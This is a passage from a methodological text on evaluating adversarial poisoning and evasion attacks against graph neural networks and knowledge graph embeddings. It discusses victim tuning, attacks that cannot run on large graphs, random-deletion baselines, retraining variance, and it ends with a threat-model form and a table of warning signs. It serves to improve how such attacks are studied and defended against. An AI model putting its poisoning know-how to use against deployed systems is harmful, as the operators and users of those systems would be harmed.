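Many attack studies train the victim with fixed settings, often copied from an earlier paper. A company would normally try several settings and deploy the model that works best. Ngo and colleagues compared the two approaches and found that tuning changed the misclassification rate by 5 points on average, with individual changes ranging from a 16-point fall to a 19-point rise.

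Tuned victims were generally easier to attack on Cora and Citeseer. Against GIN, one of the ordinary networks, SGA's poisoning results differed by an average of 15 points between tuned and untuned victims. On PubMed, tuning sometimes made victims more robust, especially GraphSAGE. An evaluator therefore can't correct results from an untuned victim by always adjusting them in the same direction.

Tuning the victim models also changed the ranking of the attacks. Against GIN and GraphSAGE, it lowered the success of the L1D-RND baseline by 9 points on average and moved it down 2.7 places out of seven. With untuned victims, L1D-RND would have looked competitive with several published attacks.

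The evaluator should choose the settings before running any attack, using only the data the operator would have. Under evasion, that means clean data. Under poisoning, an operator who never saw the original graph would have to tune on the edited one. Ngo and colleagues instead keep the settings they chose on clean data. The difference probably matters little for a single edit but could matter for an attack that changes 10% of the links.

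### Graphs too large for most attacks

On OGB-Arxiv, Ngo and colleagues could finish testing only two published attacks and the baseline, against two victim models, within their 120-hour limit. FGA and PGD ran out of memory because they store a number for every possible link. With 169,343 nodes, that is 28.7 billion numbers, or more than 100 gigabytes. Nettack fitted in memory but took about 21 minutes to choose one edit for one target. At that rate, attacking 50 targets for each of three trainings would take 52 hours for the smallest budget alone.

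SGA took half a second per target because it searches only a small part of the graph around each one. It was the weakest of the six published attacks against a GCN on Cora, but the strongest of those that ran on OGB-Arxiv. PR-BCD, the strongest on Cora, did worse than the baseline in most tests against GraphSAGE.

A model on a large graph may therefore look robust because the best attacks cannot run on it. OGB-Arxiv is tiny compared with Ant Financial's payment graph, which has 6.23 billion nodes. An evaluator with a graph of that size could cut out the region around each target and run the slower attacks there. Under evasion, this gives the same result as attacking the full graph if the region contains everything that can affect the prediction, including the nodes that an attacker could link to the target. In practice, the evaluator would have to sample those nodes and report the sample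 size.

### Subtracting a baseline

Baselines matter just as much for knowledge graph embeddings. In deletion tests by Bhardwaj and colleagues, the best attack on DistMult lowered the MRR from 1.00 to 0.56 on FB15k-237 and to 0.25 on WN18RR. Judged by these drops alone, the attack seems a little under twice as strong on WN18RR.

A comparison with 100 random deletions from anywhere in the graph shows how much the attacker gained by choosing the edits carefully:

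effect of the choice = MRR after random edits − MRR after chosen edits

| Graph | MRR after random deletions | MRR after the best attack | Total fall from 1.00 | Effect of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| WN18RR | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Random deletions account for 0.32 of the total fall of 0.44 on FB15k-237, but only 0.03 of the 0.75 on WN18RR. Choosing the deletions well accounts for the rest, which is 0.12 on FB15k-237 and 0.72, six times as much, on WN18RR.

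Even the remaining 0.12 is uncertain. On FB15k-237, the new model still ranked the correct answer first in 53% of predictions after random deletions, compared with 39% after the best attack. If the two results came from independent samples of 100, this 14-point difference would be only about twice its standard error of about 7 points. The 0.56 is also the lowest of ten attack results, and picking the lowest tends to select attacks that did well by chance.

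Subtraction can also understate an attack's effect, because a target that would have dropped to tenth place anyway has little score left to lose. Dividing the difference by the score after random edits can account for this. The best attack removed 18% of the score left after random deletions on FB15k-237 and 74% on WN18RR, so the two graphs still differ widely.

The right baseline depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. Comparing the attack with random deletions near the target measures how much the attacker gains by choosing well among the neighbouring triples. If the random deletions can be anywhere in the graph, the difference also includes the gain from knowing to delete near the target.

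### Why top-ranked targets fall after retraining

Random deletions do a surprising amount of damage on FB15k-237. A hundred triples are 0.04% of the training data, and most of them have nothing to do with the targets. Adding 100 random triples, which removes no information, lowered DistMult's MRR to 0.66. The common factor in these tests is that the model was retrained.

A likely explanation is that some targets ranked first by luck. Training starts from random numbers and processes the triples in random order, so a triple's rank varies between training runs. If the evaluator keeps only the triples that ranked first in one run, the selection includes some that usually rank lower. Many of these drop from first place in the next run, with or without an attack.

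Suppose a test set has 100 triples. Twenty of them always rank first, and the other 80 rank first in a quarter of trainings and fourth in the rest. A typical training puts 40 triples first, made up of the 20 reliable ones and 20 lucky ones from the other 80. The evaluator picks these 40 as targets, and their MRR is 1.00. After retraining on the same data, the reliable triples still score 1, while the lucky ones score 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.44 on average. The targets' MRR falls to 0.72 although nobody has edited the graph. The expected MRR over all 100 triples is 0.55 both times, so the usual measure of the model's quality would not show this drop.

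Embedding models do behave somewhat like this. Zhu, Potyka and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Multiplicity of Knowledge Graph Embeddings in Link Prediction*, found that models with almost equal performance can give conflicting predictions. Méroué, Gandon and Monnin (2026), in *Link Prediction or Perdition*, trained seven kinds of model five times each, changing only the random seeds. The MRR usually varied by less than 0.01, but for most models about 40% of the top-ranked answers differed between two training runs. TransE was more consistent, with at least 80% agreement between runs. It was also the model that random deletions harmed least on FB15k-237 in Bhardwaj and colleagues' experiments.

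The explanation also fits the difference between the two graphs. *Oracle, will I ever learn?* (Méroué, Gandon and Monnin, 2026) trained DistMult 20 times and compared its average MRR with the MRR from each query's best rank across the 20 runs. On FB15k-237 the average was 0.34 and the best-of-20 score was 0.46. On WN18RR the figures were 0.48 and 0.53, so luck seems to matter less there. Most WN18RR queries were either easy for nearly every kind of model or too hard for all of them.

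Selection was also stricter on FB15k-237. DistMult ranked 1,183 of the dataset's 20,438 test triples first (6%), compared with 1,109 of 2,924 on WN18RR (38%). With a stricter cut-off, a larger share of the selected cases usually qualify by chance.

All this is still an inference. The 40% figure covers all test queries, including those the models get wrong, and correct top-ranked answers may well be more stable. Bhardwaj and colleagues do not report results for retraining without edits, the control that would settle the question.

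To run this control, the evaluator retrains the victim on the original graph with, say, ten new random seeds and averages the MRR of the same targets. If the result on FB15k-237 is about 0.68, the random deletions did no additional harm. If it is close to 1.00, the explanation is wrong, and even unrelated deletions damage the model. Reusing the old seed would not test this, because on the same hardware it should reproduce the original model.

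Using one seed for both the clean and the edited graph does not help either, because deleting a triple can change the order of the training triples. In *Link Prediction or Perdition*, Méroué and colleagues found that changing only this order caused about as much instability as changing every source of randomness together. Using a different graphics card had an effect of similar size, even with every seed fixed.

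An evaluator can reduce the problem by choosing targets that rank first in several clean training runs. These will be the easier triples, so the result applies to predictions the model makes reliably. The control is still necessary, but its MRR should be much closer to 1.00.

Poisoning tests on graph neural networks need the same control. RUNG, a defence that reduces the weight of suspicious links, misclassified 2% of targets on Squirrel under evasion and 11% under poisoning, each after one L1D-RND edit. The edit may have harmed training, or retraining alone may have changed the predictions for some targets. Retraining is most likely to change the predictions for the 10 targets with the smallest margins.

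### A form for stating a threat model

An evaluation is easier to judge if it states its assumptions and controls in one place. The form below adds the choices in this section to the five parts of a threat model. The right-hand column describes the deletion attacks by Bhardwaj and colleagues on DistMult for FB15k-237.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | Lower the rank of true triples |
| Timing | Poisoning, followed by training a new model |
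| Access to the model | Architecture and learned vectors, plus the loss function for some attacks |
| Access to the data | The training graph |
| Permitted edits | Delete triples that contain the target's subject or object |
| Budget | 1 deletion per target, 100 in total |
| Targets | 100 chosen at random from the 1,183 test triples that the victim ranked first |
| Separate or joint | Edits chosen separately and, it appears, merged into one graph |
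| Victim | 200 numbers per vector, settings tuned by hand and kept for the new model |
| Defence | None |
| Attacks tried | Seven influence estimates and three earlier attacks |
| Baselines | Random deletions near the targets and anywhere |
| Retraining without edits | Not reported |
| Repeated trainings | No spread reported |
| Result | MRR of 0.56 after the best attack, 0.68 after random deletions anywhere |

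The result on FB15k-237 is hard to interpret for the reasons given in the entries on retraining and repeated trainings. These gaps matter much less on WN18RR, because random deletions barely lowered the MRR there.

A study can also leave an entry open on purpose. For example, an evaluator who doesn't know whether outsiders can read the graph could fill in the form twice, once for each case, and report both results.

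### Warning signs

Each sign in this table can have a harmless explanation, and the check in the second column usually takes much less work than a new evaluation.

| Warning sign | Check |
|---|---|
| All targets start with a perfect score | Retrain without edits, using several seeds, and measure the damage from that result |
| Random edits do nearly as much harm as chosen ones | Report the difference between them and how much it varies between trainings |
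| A study reports one success rate for all targets | Break the rate down by the target's number of links |
| A defence has a misclassification rate close to zero | Count the links it keeps, and compare its clean accuracy with that of a model without links |
| A simple baseline beats a published attack | Treat the published result as a failed search, and keep the stronger result |
| An older attack does much worse than in its own paper, like influence functions against ConvE in the LLMAtKGE comparison | Run the original code on the original targets |
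| The victim's settings come from another paper | Tune the victim on the data its operator would have |
| Two attacks differ by less than the spread between runs | Add data splits and trainings, or report a tie |
| A defence has faced only attacks designed for other models | Design an attack for that defence |
| All the graphs are small citation networks | Add a larger graph and one where links often join different classes |
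| Some attacks are missing from the results for a large graph | Find out whether they ran out of time or memory, and try them on the region around each target |
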